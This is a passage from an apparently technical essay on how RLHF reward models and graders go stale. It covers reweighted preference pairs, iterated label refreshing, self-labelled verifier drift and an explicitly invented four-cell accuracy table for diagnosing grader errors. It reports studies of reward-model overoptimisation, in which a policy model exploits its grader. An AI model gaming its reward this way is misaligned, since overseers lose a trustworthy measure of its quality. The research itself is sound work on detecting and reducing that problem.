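weight = (current probability of the better response × current probability of the worse one) / (the same product for the starting version)

If the current model is three times as likely to write the better response and half as likely to write the worse one, the pair's weight is 1.5.

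In a summarisation task, the language model Pythia-1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with two such updates and 62.9% with ordinary training, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled the data and judged the results.

The reweighting may explain little of this gain. Ordinary training penalises a model for moving away from its starting version, and Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference point of this penalty at each update. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that had become a billion times less likely still kept 98% of its original weight. The researchers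 don't report a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, a comparison that would show what the weights contribute.

### New responses need new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also refreshed the labels in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of people, and a small reward model trained on those labels. The 410-million-parameter language model then trained on the small model's rewards.

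After one round, the true quality of the responses collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting version. After four rounds, this no longer happened, even when the small reward model used only the newest labels. That reward model had no more data than in the first round, so the fresher responses must have helped. Keeping the labels from every round worked best, but it used four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds and held the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of keeping old labels seems to come from quantity.

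This procedure resembles DAgger, with the responses as the states and the labelling model as the expert. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The labels used to update a grader have to come from outside it. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a frozen verifier's rank correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the image generator it graded changed. When the researchers updated the verifier on new images that it had labelled itself, the correlation recovered only briefly each time, to 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth.

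How quickly a grader goes out of date varies widely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models for a production chat system that ranked only about 55% to 60% of pairs correctly in later batches of ordinary chat data, where guessing would give 50%. They improved on a batch after training on it. Those batches may have differed in their topics and in people's preferences as well as in the responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), however, found no sign that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had learned to exploit its judge over 100 steps of training. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy. The run was short, and the answers were checkable.

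### A test with four cells

Singh and colleagues' graders were trained on GPT-4o's critiques but wrote their own when tested, so both response shift and exposure bias may contribute to their drop in performance on strong responses. A developer can separate the two effects by testing the same grader on familiar and new responses, using both gold critiques and the grader's own critiques for each set. The gold critiques of new responses should come from the same source as those used in training, and whoever writes them should not know the correct verdict, because the critique could reveal it.

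The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Grader | Familiar responses, gold critiques | Familiar responses, own critiques | New responses, gold critiques | New responses, own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 78% | 76% |
| B | 90% | 78% | 89% | 77% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 86% | 70% |

Three differences describe each grader:

response effect = familiar with gold − new with gold

critique effect = familiar with gold − familiar with own

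interaction = (new with gold − new with own) − (familiar with gold − familiar with own)

Together they add up to the whole drop from the first cell to the last.

Grader A has a response effect of 12 points, a critique effect of 2 and no interaction. Its developer should label responses from newer models and add them to the training data. Training the score on self-written critiques could recover at most about 2 points.

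Grader B has a response effect of 1 point and a critique effect of 12. It handles new responses well when the critique is good, so training on more of them would add little. Its developer should instead train the score on the grader's own critiques. A grader with two large effects and no interaction would need both changes.

Grader C loses 4 points when the responses are new, 4 when it uses its own critiques, and 20 when both are true, so the interaction is 12 points. It may make mistakes when critiquing new responses that it never makes on familiar ones, and then base its scores on those mistakes. Training on new responses with gold critiques, or on old responses with its own critiques, would not expose it to these mistakes. Its developer should have it critique the new responses, then train it to score them from those critiques, using verdicts from people or another reliable source as the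 targets.

As in *MM-RLHF*, the 16-point gap between gold and self-written critiques reflects both exposure bias and the quality of the critiques. Training a copy of grader C to score familiar responses using its own critiques would help separate the two. If the copy reached 82% on new responses with its own critiques, exposure bias would explain 12 of the 16 points. If it reached only 71%, critique quality would be the main problem, and the developer should improve that first.

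New responses may also be harder to judge. Training a copy of grader A on them would test this. If the copy also scored only 78% on new responses with gold critiques, refreshing the data would not be worthwhile.

The test needs many pairs because the interaction combines the random error of four accuracies. With 2,500 pairs per cell and accuracies around 80%, the interaction's standard error is about 1.6 points if the cells are independent, so an interaction of less than 3 points could easily be chance. Using the same pairs with both kinds of critique should reduce this error.
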